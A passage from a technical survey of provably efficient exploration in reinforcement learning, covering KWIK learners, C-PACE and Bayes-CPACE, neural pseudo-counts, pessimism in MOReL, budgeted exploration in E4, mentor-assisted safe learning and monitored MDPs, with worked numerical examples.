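Li and colleagues use a route-finding problem to show why ordinary regression is not enough. The cost of each edge in a network is a weighted sum of three known features, but the weights are unknown. The agent first takes the middle of three routes, which costs 13. Weights of (1, 1, 1) fit everything it has seen and predict a cost of 14 for each of the other routes. If the agent trusts this fit, it takes the middle route forever, although the top route costs only 12.

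A KWIK learner can work out from the observed edges that the bottom route costs 14, even without knowing the weights. The top route has an edge whose cost does not follow from the data, so the learner answers "I don't know" for that edge. The agent optimistically assumes that the edge is free, tries it and finds the best route. With $d$ features and no noise, the learner answers "I don't know" at most $d$ times.

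Such a learner directly determines the known set $K$, which contains the state-action pairs for which it makes a prediction. Every other pair gets an optimistic value. The model is accurate on $K$ by definition. Each "I don't know" is an escape event, so $B(\varepsilon,\delta)$ bounds the number of escapes and replaces $\zeta$, up to a constant, in the general theorem of Strehl and colleagues.

To predict the probability of heads for a coin, for example, a learner can answer "I don't know" until it has seen

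$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

tosses, which is 185 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. R-max in effect runs a separate learner of this kind for each state-action pair. The modelling routine of metric-E3 has a bound of $mN(\alpha)$.

Noise can make the bound much worse. For linear functions of $d$ features, it raises the bound from $d$ to about $d^3/\varepsilon^4$, or from 3 to 270,000 when $d = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Later theoretical work uses linear structure in MDPs directly and, according to *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025), replaces visit counts with confidence sets over the features.

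The ban on mistakes can also force a learner to answer "I don't know" many times. Suppose the output is true only if certain of $n$ yes-or-no features, unknown to the learner, are all present. A learner that may guess "false" when unsure makes at most $n+1$ mistakes. Li and colleagues show that a KWIK learner may have to answer "I don't know" on the order of $2^{n/2}$ times. For 40 features, that is about a million times, compared with at most 41 mistakes for the guessing learner. An agent cannot use the guessing learner, because a wrong "false" might keep it away from a state forever, and it would then never see the output that corrects the mistake.

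The KWIK framework assumes that the learner can represent the true function. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) treats this assumption as a major limitation and studies learners whose models can only approximate the environment.

### C-PACE: smooth values instead of local models

Kakade and colleagues left the modelling and planning routines to the user. Pazis and Parr (2013), in *PAC Optimal Exploration in Continuous Space Markov Decision Processes*, criticise them for this and for assuming that the local models are accurate everywhere with certainty. Their own algorithm, C-PACE, needs no model of the dynamics. It assumes instead that the optimal Q-values are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that they change at a limited rate:

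$$|Q^*(s,a)-Q^*(s',a')| \le L\,d\big((s,a),(s',a')\big).$$

The agent stores samples of the form $(s_j,a_j,r_j,s'_j)$. To estimate the value of a pair, it finds the $k$ nearest samples and computes

$$\tilde{Q}(s,a) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\min\left\{Q_{\max},\; r_j+\gamma\max_{a'}\tilde{Q}(s'_j,a') + L\,d_j\right\},$$

where $d_j$ is the distance to sample $j$ and $Q_{\max}$ is the highest possible value. Missing neighbours count as $Q_{\max}$. The term $L\,d_j$ is an exploration bonus that grows with distance. Suppose $k = 1$, $L = 10$ and $Q_{\max} = 20$, and the nearest sample has a value of 12. A pair at distance 0.03 then has an estimate of 12.3, a pair at distance 0.4 has an estimate of 16, and beyond 0.8 the estimate is 20, as in R-max.

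A pair is known if its $k$-th nearest sample is within $\varepsilon_d/L$, so distance adds at most $\varepsilon_d$ to the estimate. In the example, $\varepsilon_d = 0.2$ gives a radius of 0.02. The agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. If the pair is unknown, the agent stores the new sample and recomputes all its estimates. Otherwise it discards the sample.

For the proof, Pazis and Parr use the 2006 version of the known state-action MDP, with a one-time reward of $\tilde{Q}(s,a)$ for every unknown pair. They split the tolerated error into $\varepsilon_K$ for escapes, $\varepsilon_T$ for cutting off the horizon, $\varepsilon_d$ for distance and $\varepsilon_s$ for sampling noise. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent is within

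$$\frac{2\varepsilon_K+2\varepsilon_T+\varepsilon_d+2\varepsilon_s}{1-\gamma}$$

of the best policy for the true MDP on all but

$$\frac{2Q_{\max}}{\varepsilon_K}\ln\frac{R_{\max}}{\varepsilon_T}\left(kN+\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right)$$

steps, where $N$ is the covering number at radius $\varepsilon_d/L$. The number of neighbours $k$ must be about $(Q_{\max}/\varepsilon_s)^2\ln(2N/\delta)$.

Suppose the state space is the unit square, with two actions, $\gamma = 0.95$, $L = 10$, $\delta = 0.05$ and a tolerated loss of 2, a tenth of the largest possible value. Setting $\varepsilon_K$ and $\varepsilon_T$ to 0.01 and the other two errors to 0.02 gives a radius of 0.002 and a covering number of 500,000. Each estimate must then average about 17 million neighbours, and the bound is about $1.5 \times 10^{17}$ steps. In a deterministic environment one neighbour is enough, which reduces the bound to about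 9 billion steps.

The bound also depends heavily on $L$. If two points 0.01 apart have values of 5 and 15 because a thin wall separates them, $L$ must be at least 1,000, and the covering number of the square rises by a factor of 10,000. Pazis and Parr acknowledge that many obvious distance functions need a large $L$ or are not smooth at all. They suggest that future algorithms should find suitable distance functions automatically.

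More dimensions have a similar effect. *Theoretically Principled Deep RL Acceleration via Nearest Neighbor Function Approximation* (2021) gives a regret bound of $H\,N(\epsilon) + 2\epsilon LKH$ for a related method in deterministic MDPs, over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps. Here $N(\epsilon)$ is the number of neighbourhoods of radius $\epsilon$ needed to cover the space. A smaller radius makes the estimates more accurate but leaves more neighbourhoods to visit. With a million episodes, $L = 1$ and the best radius, the bound averages 0.03 per step in a square and 0.38 in a six-dimensional cube.

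### A simulated HIV treatment

Despite these numbers, C-PACE solved a simulated HIV treatment problem with six continuous state variables, which are the concentrations of healthy and infected cells, virus particles and immune cells. Every five days the agent decides whether to give each of two drugs, which have side effects. The patient starts in a stable unhealthy state, and the agent has to plan a long sequence of treatments to reach a stable healthy state in which the immune system controls the virus without drugs.

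Random treatment never took the patient far from the unhealthy state. Several PAC algorithms that divide the space into cells made no meaningful progress after days of computation. C-PACE found a good policy in fewer than 500 episodes. By episode 1,000, it cycled the drugs on and off until the patient reached the healthy state, then stopped them.

C-PACE could use $k = 1$ because the simulation is deterministic. Pazis and Parr chose $L$ by cross-validation and report that performance was robust over several orders of magnitude of $L$. However, the theorem assumes that $L$ is not too low, which nobody could check without knowing the optimal values. They also point out that an episode lasts two years, so trying treatments on one patient after another would take centuries. *Efficient PAC-Optimal Exploration in Concurrent, Continuous State MDPs with Delayed Updates* (Pazis and Parr, 2016) extended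 the approach to agents that explore several MDPs at once, with better bounds even for a single MDP.

### Bayes-CPACE: nearness between beliefs

The guarantee for POMDP-lite assumes finitely many physical states and relies on a bonus that never increases. Lee, Choudhury, Hou and Srinivasa replaced the bonus with nearest neighbours. Their *Bayes-CPACE* applies C-PACE to triples $(s,b,a)$ made up of a physical state, a belief and an action, where the belief covers a finite number of candidate MDPs. The distance between two triples is

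$$\alpha\,d\big((s_1,a_1),(s_2,a_2)\big)+\lVert b_1-b_2\rVert_1,$$

where $\alpha$ is now a weight that balances the two parts. The value estimate has the same form as in C-PACE, with the Bayes-updated belief as part of the next state. A triple is known if its $k$-th nearest sample is within $\varepsilon/(2L_Q)$, where $L_Q$ is the Lipschitz constant of the Bayes-optimal Q-values.

The known belief MDP, $\mathcal{B}_K$, keeps the rewards and transitions of the belief MDP on known triples. Any other triple gives a one-time reward equal to its current estimate, $\tilde{Q}(s,b,a)$, and leads to an absorbing state with reward 0. The belief changes during planning, unlike in the POMDP-lite version, so in the Tiger problem the plan includes the benefit of listening before opening a door.

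With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent is within $7\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the Bayes-optimal policy on all but

$$\frac{2Q_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\left(kN_{\mathcal{B}}+\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right)\ln\frac{R_{\max}}{\varepsilon}$$

steps, where $N_{\mathcal{B}}$ is the covering number of the triples the agent can reach from its initial belief. Most of these steps cost computation rather than real experience. The agent practises in advance on simulated episodes, each with a hidden MDP drawn from the prior, and then uses the finished policy.

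#### Are the values smooth in the belief?

*Bayes-CPACE* derives the smoothness of the Q-values from two assumptions. Within each candidate MDP, rewards and transition probabilities must be Lipschitz continuous, and updating two beliefs on the same outcome must never move them further apart. Tiger violates the second assumption. Suppose one agent has heard "left" once and another has heard it twice, so they assign probabilities of 0.85 and 0.97 to the tiger being behind the left door. If both now hear "right", the probabilities fall to 0.50 and 0.85, and the L1 distance between their beliefs grows from 0.24 to 0.70.

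The theorem does not need the assumption about Bayes' rule, because it requires only smooth values, and the values are smooth without that assumption. The value of any fixed plan, including how it responds to later observations, is an average over the candidate MDPs, weighted by the belief. If all values lie between 0 and $V_{\max}$, then moving the belief by an L1 distance of $x$ changes this average by at most $xV_{\max}/2$. The Bayes-optimal value is the highest such average over all plans, so it cannot change any faster. A similar argument covers changes in the physical state.

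This argument also gives a smaller constant for changes in belief. For $\gamma = 0.95$ and rewards of at most 1, the constant is 10 instead of the 400 from the paper's proof, so neighbourhoods in the belief space can be 40 times as wide.

#### How the covering number grows

A belief over $n$ candidate MDPs has $n-1$ free probabilities, so the covering number of the belief space grows exponentially with $n$. The beliefs whose probabilities are all multiples of 1/19 give a lower bound. There are $\binom{18+n}{n-1}$ of them, and any two are more than 0.1 apart in L1 distance.

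| Candidate MDPs | Beliefs more than 0.1 apart, at least |
|---|---|
| 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 210 |
| 5 | 8,855 |
| 10 | 6.9 million |
| 20 | 35 billion |

Each of these numbers is multiplied by the covering number of the physical state-action space if the agent can reach every combination of belief, state and action, but often it can reach far fewer. In Tiger, the belief depends only on how many more reports favour one door than the other. At a distance of 0.1, the reachable beliefs have a covering number of 5, compared with 20 for all beliefs over two candidates.

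The designer can shrink the space further by solving each candidate MDP in advance. When the agent is nearly certain which candidate is correct, it uses that candidate's Q-value and needs no samples. The agent can also replace the cap $Q_{\max}$ with the highest Q-value among the candidates that are still possible, which reduces exploration of actions that are poor in all of them.

#### Experiments

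Lee, Choudhury and colleagues compared four algorithms on small problems. In their version of the five-state chain, the slip probability is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, chosen at random for each episode. In the Light-Dark variant of Tiger, the agent must first walk to a wall to locate the tiger, and the continuous version adds a little noise to each move. The table gives the average total reward.

| Problem | QMDP | POMDP-lite | SARSOP | Bayes-CPACE |
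|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 16.5 | 11.8 | 17.8 | 18.0 |
| Chain | 12.9 | 13.0 | 13.4 | 14.3 |
| Light-Dark Tiger | 0 | 15.1 | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| Light-Dark Tiger, continuous | 0 | – | – | 25.4 |

In Tiger, the results of Bayes-CPACE and SARSOP are indistinguishable, with margins of error of 1.4 and 1.9. The clearest result comes from the continuous task, where QMDP never went to look for the tiger and earned no reward. None of the problems had more than three candidate MDPs, so the experiments do not test the exponential growth. They also used only discrete actions. With continuous actions, the agent would have to approximate the best action, and the guarantee might no longer hold.

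### Neural estimates of what is known

If an agent sees camera images, pixel space contains far too many neighbourhoods to explore individually, and the distance between two images may be only weakly related to the difference in their values. Researchers therefore train neural networks to estimate how familiar a state is.

A pseudo-count is an estimate of how often the agent has seen a state or others like it. One kind uses a model that assigns a probability to each observation. If the model assigns probability $\rho$ to an observation before training on it once more and $\rho'$ afterwards, the pseudo-count is

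$$\hat{N} = \frac{\rho(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) works this out for a simple model that has four possible observations and starts each one's count at 1. If an observation has occurred 3 times in 10, then $\rho = 4/14$ and $\rho' = 5/15$, so the pseudo-count is 4, the true count plus one.

Training such a model on images can take a lot of computation. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) uses a method that needs less to guide a search through a language model's reasoning steps, where nearly every internal state is unique. Each time a state occurs, the network is given several new random labels of +1 or −1 and learns to predict them. Its best prediction for each label is the average over the state's $n$ occurrences, which has a mean square of $1/n$. The square root of the network's mean squared output therefore works as a $1/\sqrt{n}$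 bonus, like the one in MBIE-EB. After 100 occurrences it is about 0.1.

Another, closely related approach is to train several networks and measure how much their predictions disagree. According to *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025), an ensemble trained to predict random noise with mean zero also yields pseudo-counts.

None of these methods controls how a network generalises. A network may classify a new corridor as familiar because it resembles a hundred others, and the agent may then never find the reward at its end. Such an error violates the optimism condition of the general theorem. Later training can also change the network's output for old states, making them look new again, so the number of escapes has no fixed limit. In metric-E3 and C-PACE, by contrast, the distance function determines in advance which states may share data, and the agent keeps its old samples.

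Part of the guarantee still holds if the uncertainty estimates are reliable. In *SOMBRL*, Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) plan with the average of the learned models and add a bonus proportional to the uncertainty, much as Sorg and colleagues did for finite MDPs. They prove that total regret over $N$ episodes is at most of order $\Gamma_N^{3/2}\sqrt{N}$, where $\Gamma_N$ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics, so the average regret per episode tends to zero for many smooth environments. The theorem covers Gaussian processes, whose uncertainty has an exact formula, and Sukhija and colleagues say that it extends to other well-calibrated models. With a common choice of Gaussian process, $\Gamma_N$ grows as a power of $\log N$. The exponent is one more than the number of state and control variables, which makes it 89 for the simulated humanoid in their experiments.

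Most of the experiments used ensembles of neural networks, which nobody has proved to be calibrated, and a bonus weight tuned during training. The results were still good. A remote-controlled car learned a parking manoeuvre with a drift in 20 real-world trials, while the same learner without the bonus succeeded in only one of five attempts and ended up not moving in the others. On video input, the bonus made little difference in most tasks, but in the Atari game Venture, where rewards are rare, the agent without it scored no points.

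Exploration with ensembles requires separating uncertainty due to limited data from noise in the environment. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* shows that the total spread of an ensemble's predictions mixes the two when some states are noisier than others. In one example, the spread is largest in a noisy region where the model already has plenty of data and the expected information gain is low. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) finds further difficulties in passing uncertainty between the values of different states. Its algorithm, which includes several fixes for these, outperformed strong baselines on hard exploration benchmarks.

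Proofs of near-optimal rates for similar methods still assume finite MDPs. *Quantile of Means* (2026) notes that it is unclear why ensembles produce the optimism an agent needs, and proves an optimal regret bound for one ensemble method in finite-horizon MDPs without using counts. Ma and Lee do not use an explicit known set, and they write that EUBRL can in principle use any Bayesian model. However, their bounds depend on the numbers of states and actions, so they become infinite in a continuous space.

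## Irreversible actions and the pessimistic absorbing state

An optimistic agent learns what an action does by taking it, which works only if it can recover from a mistake. Suppose an agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ has two actions. The safe one gives a reward of 0.5 and leaves the agent where it is, so repeating it forever is worth $0.5/0.05 = 10$. The other, which the agent has never tried, leads to a state with no rewards and no way out. R-max values the untried action at 20, the highest possible value. It values the safe action at $0.5 + 0.95 \times 20 = 19.5$, because the agent could still take the untried action one step later. The agent therefore takes the untried action immediately and never receives another reward.

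By the PAC-MDP standard, this agent has taken one bad step, which lost a value of 10. As with the one-way door, none of its later steps count as bad. If the untried action had given no reward and left the agent where it was, the loss would have been only 0.5, but the number of bad steps would still have been one for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.5.

The regret that Ma and Lee bound for EUBRL has the same weakness, because it also compares the agent with the best policy from its current state. In the example, this regret stops growing at 10, even though after a million steps the agent is half a million behind in total reward compared with one that always took the safe action. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, argue that such measures are unsuitable when some errors are irreparable. For example, a self-driving car cannot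 make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards.

### Assuming that there are no traps

For average rewards, Kearns and Singh assume that a policy earns the same in the long run from every starting state, which holds in what they call unichain MDPs. This assumption rules out the example, because always taking the safe action earns 0.5 per step from the first state and 0 from the trap.

The assumption also excludes harmless environments. In the three-state lock from the R-max section, a policy that goes back in state 0 and forward in state 2 earns 0 forever from state 0 and 1 per step from state 2, so the lock is not unichain. Yet the agent can get from any state to any other. This property is enough to rule out traps, and MDPs that have it are called communicating.

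Brafman and Tennenholtz judge every policy by its worst starting state, as Kearns and Singh do when they drop the unichain assumption. In a communicating MDP this does not lower the target, because the best achievable average is the same from every state. In the lock, always going forward earns 1 per step in the long run from every state, so the target is 1. In the example with the trap, every policy has a value of 0, so the target is 0 and an agent that walks into the trap still meets it.

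They anticipate the objection that this makes the task too easy. They reply that if one action is right and any other leads to a very poor state, an agent without prior knowledge cannot be expected to guess the right one. It can learn only about states it can visit many times. They therefore consider their results mainly interesting for irreducible games, in which every state can be reached from every other, whatever fixed strategies the players choose.

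### Reversing the sign

An agent can avoid the trap by assigning unknown actions the lowest possible value instead of the highest. With rewards between 0 and 1, that value is 0, as in E3's exploitation plan. The safe action is then worth 10 and the untried one 0, so the agent stays where it is. If the untried action would give a reward of 1 per step forever, the agent never finds out. The table gives the total discounted reward in both cases.

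| The untried action | Optimistic agent | Pessimistic agent | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads to the trap | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Pays 1 per step forever | 20 | 10 | 20 |

In the second case, every step the pessimistic agent takes is bad by the PAC-MDP standard. But, as in E3, the agent's return is at least what it plans for, apart from estimation errors on known pairs.

No single rule for valuing unknown actions is right in every environment. Plaut and colleagues give an example called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing distinguishes the two actions beforehand, so no algorithm can guarantee a high reward without further assumptions.

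With a prior, the agent can calculate whether to try the unknown action. Let $p$ be the probability that the action pays 1 per step forever, and $1-p$ the probability that it leads to the trap. Trying it is worth $20p$ on average, so the Bayes-optimal agent tries it only if $p$ is above 0.5. If the agent could return to the safe action after one wasted step, trying would be worth $20p + 9.5(1-p)$, and the threshold would be about 0.05. The belief MDP accounts for irreversibility automatically, but exploration bonuses generally do not. In Hunt the Wumpus, for instance, the variance bonus was highest where the agent was least sure it would survive.

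### MOReL: pessimism about a fixed dataset

Pessimism does much less harm if the agent could not have explored anyway. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has to learn a policy from a fixed set of recorded transitions, without collecting more. *MOReL* (Kidambi et al., 2020) adapts the known state-action MDP to this setting. It assumes that the agent knows the reward function, with rewards between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, and has to learn only the transition dynamics.

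The agent first fits a model $\hat{P}$ to the data. It then classifies a pair $(s,a)$ as known if it can guarantee that

$$D_{TV}\left(\hat{P}(\cdot|s,a),\,P(\cdot|s,a)\right) \le \alpha,$$

where the total variation distance $D_{TV}$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. A pair counts as unknown if the agent lacks this guarantee, even if the model happens to be accurate there. Since a good model can generalise, a known pair need not appear in the data.

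In the pessimistic MDP, known pairs keep their modelled transitions. Unknown pairs lead to an absorbing state called HALT, which gives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step. With $\kappa = R_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, HALT has a value of $-20$, the lowest possible. The agent plans in this MDP and outputs the resulting policy.

The analysis resembles that of R-max with the sign of the escape term reversed. Model errors on known pairs change a policy's value by at most $2\gamma R_{\max}\alpha/(1-\gamma)^2$. Apart from these errors, HALT can only lower the value. It lowers it by at most $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, discounted to the time when the policy first takes an unknown pair. If the agent knows the distribution of starting states and plans exactly, its policy $\pi_{\text{out}}$ satisfies

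$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{out}}) \le \frac{4\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha + \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,E\left[\gamma^{T_U}\right],$$

where $J$ is the expected value from the start and $T_U$ is the step at which the optimal policy $\pi^*$ first takes an unknown pair. The model error counts twice because the model may undervalue $\pi^*$ and overvalue $\pi_{\text{out}}$.

For $\gamma = 0.95$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, the first term is about 1.5. If the optimal policy stays among known pairs for 100 steps, the second term is 0.24. If it leaves them after 10 steps, the second term is 24, more than half the distance between the lowest and highest possible values. An R-max agent gains a sample each time it escapes, so its escapes eventually stop, but an offline agent collects no new samples, so the second term does not shrink unless someone supplies better data.

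Kidambi and colleagues prove that this loss is largely unavoidable. Suppose $\gamma = 0.95$ and the optimal policy spends 1.7 per cent of its discounted time on pairs missing from the data. In the worst case, any offline algorithm has a loss of at least 0.56. MOReL's upper bound on the loss in this case, with unlimited data, is about 13. The two bounds differ by a constant factor of 8 times a logarithmic factor. With unlimited data and exact planning, MOReL's policy is at least as good as the one that collected the data.

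In practice, no one can guarantee the accuracy of a neural network's predictions. The implementation trains four networks on the same data and classifies a state-action pair as unknown if any two of their predictions differ by more than a tuned threshold. The theorem does not cover this test, because all four networks can agree on a wrong prediction.

The experiments used four simulated bodies learning to move, with five million-step datasets for each. MOReL had the highest average score on 12 of the 20 datasets, and the next best algorithm led on 5. On D4RL, a benchmark suite, MOReL came first on 5 of 12 datasets and averaged 64, compared with 55 for the runner-up, CQL. Its scores depended heavily on the quality of the data. On the four-legged Ant task, it scored 3,663 with data from a partly trained policy and 1,001 with data from a random one.

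Kidambi and colleagues also tested an agent that planned in the learned model without HALT. It often did as well as earlier algorithms at first, but on three of the four tasks its performance could drop quickly after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement. By then the policy was exploiting errors in the model. With HALT, learning was stable, and the value predicted by the pessimistic MDP never substantially exceeded the value in the simulator.

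Later methods mostly replace the sharp boundary between known and unknown. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts MOReL with MOPO, which was published the same year as MOReL and subtracts a penalty from the reward where the model is uncertain. MOPO relates to MOReL much as MBIE-EB relates to R-max, with a penalty in place of the bonus. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still calls MOReL the canonical method of its kind, but describes newer variants that use the uncertainty test to decide where to keep the learned values low directly. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, which extended the Simulation Lemma, drops the explicit penalty.

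An offline agent does no harm while it learns, because it uses data that someone else has already collected. If that person always took the safe action, MOReL will too. MOReL can learn that the untried action is a trap, or that it gives a reward of 1 per step, only if the data include someone taking it.

### E4: keeping enough budget to return

An agent that must collect its own data can limit the harm it does while collecting it. *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E^4)* (Bossens and Bishop, 2021) extends E3 to constrained MDPs, in which each step has a cost between 0 and $c_{\max}$ as well as a reward. The cost might represent wear, energy or damage. The agent's expected discounted future cost must stay within a budget $d$ from every state it reaches, even while it is learning.

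E3's known-state MDP is not enough to keep the agent within a cost budget. Giving its absorbing state a reward of 0 is cautious, but also giving it a cost of 0 is unsafe because the model then underestimates a policy's cost. E4 therefore reserves part of the budget for the time the agent spends in unknown states.

As in E3, an agent in a known state follows either an exploitation plan or an exploration plan, but both plans must now respect a cost limit. When the agent enters an unknown state, it begins balanced wandering. Before each further step, it checks whether it could still get back to the known states within its reserve, assuming the maximum cost at every step and the worst transition probabilities it considers possible. If not, it switches to an escape policy. Once back, it follows a low-cost policy among the known states for a full horizon before exploring again.

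Suppose $\gamma = 0.98$, the maximum cost is 1 per step and the reserve is 17.5. The reserve covers 21 steps at the maximum cost. If the agent can always return within three steps, it can wander for at most 18 steps before it has to turn back.

Bossens and Bishop prove that E4 finds a near-optimal policy among those that respect the budget. Its bound on the number of steps has the same form as E3's, with the fourth power in the number of visits per state. The agent also stays within the budget throughout learning with probability at least $1 - (UA\delta_\psi + \delta)$, where $U$ is the number of unknown states, $A$ is the number of actions, and $\delta_\psi$ is the chance that a state-action pair's true transition probabilities lie outside the range the agent considers possible.

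The theorem requires a lot of prior knowledge. The agent must start with a set of known states, a low-cost policy for staying among them, and useful bounds on the transition probabilities of states it has never visited. If it considers every transition possible, the worst case is that it never returns to the known states, and no escape policy passes the check. Bossens and Bishop suggest deriving the bounds from domain knowledge and statistical inference.

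The theorem also assumes that the MDP has a small diameter, which is the expected number of steps on the best route between the two states that are furthest apart. An MDP with a trap has an infinite diameter, so the theorem does not cover the example with the safe and untried actions. E4 protects against harm that builds up in states the agent can leave. Even then, the budget limits only the expected cost, and a single run can exceed it.

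### Asking for help

Plaut and colleagues do allow traps. Their agent can ask a mentor, who shows which action they would take in the current state. The mentor could be a doctor supervising a surgical robot or a backup driver in an autonomous car. The agent should do nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) considered an agent that can ask a mentor for help and whose only goal is to avoid a catastrophe. They proved that, in general, an algorithm either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor can always avoid one. The agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. For example, if the mentor is a driver who brakes whenever the car in front is closer than some fixed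 distance, the agent has to learn only that distance.

The agent must also be able to transfer advice between similar states. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the probability of avoiding a catastrophe when taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\pi^m$ be the mentor's policy. The assumption, called local generalization, is that

$$\left|\mu(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\right| \le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert.$$

Advice from a nearby state $s'$ is therefore almost as safe as advice for $s$ itself.

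The 2025 algorithm uses an ordinary learner to predict the mentor's action. Before following a prediction, the agent checks whether the mentor has recommended the same action in a state within distance $\varepsilon$. If so, it takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor and does what the mentor does. It also asks occasionally at random so that the learner keeps improving. A state-action pair is in effect known if the mentor has endorsed that action in a nearby state. Metric-E3 and C-PACE also use distance to decide what is known, but their agents have to try an unknown pair themselves to learn about it.

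The agent stays safe because the learner makes few wrong predictions, and each one that passes the distance test adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk. Suppose a single number describes the state and the run lasts $T = 10^8$ steps. The algorithm then sets $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ and, ignoring constants and logarithms, makes about 100 wrong predictions. The total added risk is at most about $0.01L$, and it tends to zero as $T$ grows.

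A catastrophe can cost at most the reward of the whole run, so multiplying the added risk by $T$ gives a bound on the lost reward. Plaut and colleagues measure this loss by running the agent and the mentor separately from the same starting state. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the loss grows at every step, unlike in the PAC-MDP count. For states described by $n$ numbers, both the lost reward and the number of questions grow as

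$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

up to logarithms and other factors. The averages per step therefore tend to zero. Plaut and colleagues believe that this is the first such guarantee for infinitely many states with irreversible actions and no resets.

The averages fall slowly. With $n = 1$ and all other factors ignored, the agent asks on 1 per cent of steps in a run of $10^8$. With $n = 6$, reaching the same rate takes a run of $10^{28}$ steps. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use and that an initial dataset could reduce the number of questions considerably. They also assume that the agent can measure the distance between states perfectly, which amounts to a perfect detector for unfamiliar situations.

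The guarantee is relative to the mentor, who need not be optimal. In the example, if the mentor always takes the safe action, the agent learns to do the same and never finds out whether the other action gives a reward of 1 per step. According to Plaut and colleagues, Kosoy (2019) proved that an agent can eventually do better than its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. That result assumes finitely many states and possible environments.

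### Rewards the agent never sees

Optimism can also fail without a trap, if the agent can visit a state any number of times but never sees the reward there. For example, a human supervisor may give rewards only during working hours, or a sensor may not cover part of a building. In a monitored MDP, a second process called the monitor determines whether the agent sees each reward, but the rewards count towards its total either way.

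Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, adapted MBIE-EB to this problem. If the agent never observes the reward of a state-action pair, the exploration bonus for that reward never shrinks, and the agent may keep returning to that pair forever. They therefore have the agent assume the lowest possible reward for any pair whose reward it has not yet seen. They compare the agent with the minimax-optimal policy, which is the best policy if every reward that can never be observed is as low as possible.

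This assumption creates the opposite problem, because the agent may avoid a pair whose reward it could have observed with more effort. Kazemipour and colleagues solve this by setting aside some episodes for observation, in which the agent ignores the task and plans to see rewards it has not yet seen. After $n$ failed attempts at a pair, its upper estimate of the chance of seeing the reward is $1 - e^{-\beta/n}$, where $\beta$ sets the level of confidence. With $\beta = 3$, this is 26 per cent after 10 failures and 3 per cent after 100, so the agent gradually gives up. Kazemipour and colleagues compare their separate plans for observing and earning to E3, and think a single plan would be more elegant.

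With high probability, the agent's value is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax-optimal value on all but a polynomial number of steps. The bound grows in proportion to $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the smallest non-zero probability of seeing a reward. Kazemipour and colleagues show that this dependence is essentially unavoidable in a simpler problem with a single state.

In one test, the agent had to cross a grid to a treasure with a reward of 1 while avoiding a snake with a penalty of 10 and several cells whose rewards it could never see. It could switch on a monitor, with a penalty of 0.2 per step. Even when the monitor showed rewards only 5 per cent of the time, the agent learned the minimax-optimal policy. Directed-E², the best earlier algorithm, kept visiting the hidden cells because it never corrected its random initial estimates of their rewards. The new algorithm did better on 43 of 48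 benchmarks and about equally well on the other 5. Kazemipour and colleagues tuned its parameters by hand for each environment because the values in the theorem are impractical.

The method assumes that the monitor never shows a false reward, that the agent knows the lowest possible reward, and that each episode ends with a reset. The resets matter for safety because the agent is pessimistic only about what it cannot observe, so during the observation episodes it will walk into the snake to see what happens. The hidden cells in the test carried a penalty of 10, so assuming the worst about them was correct. If one of them had held the treasure, the agent would still have avoided it.
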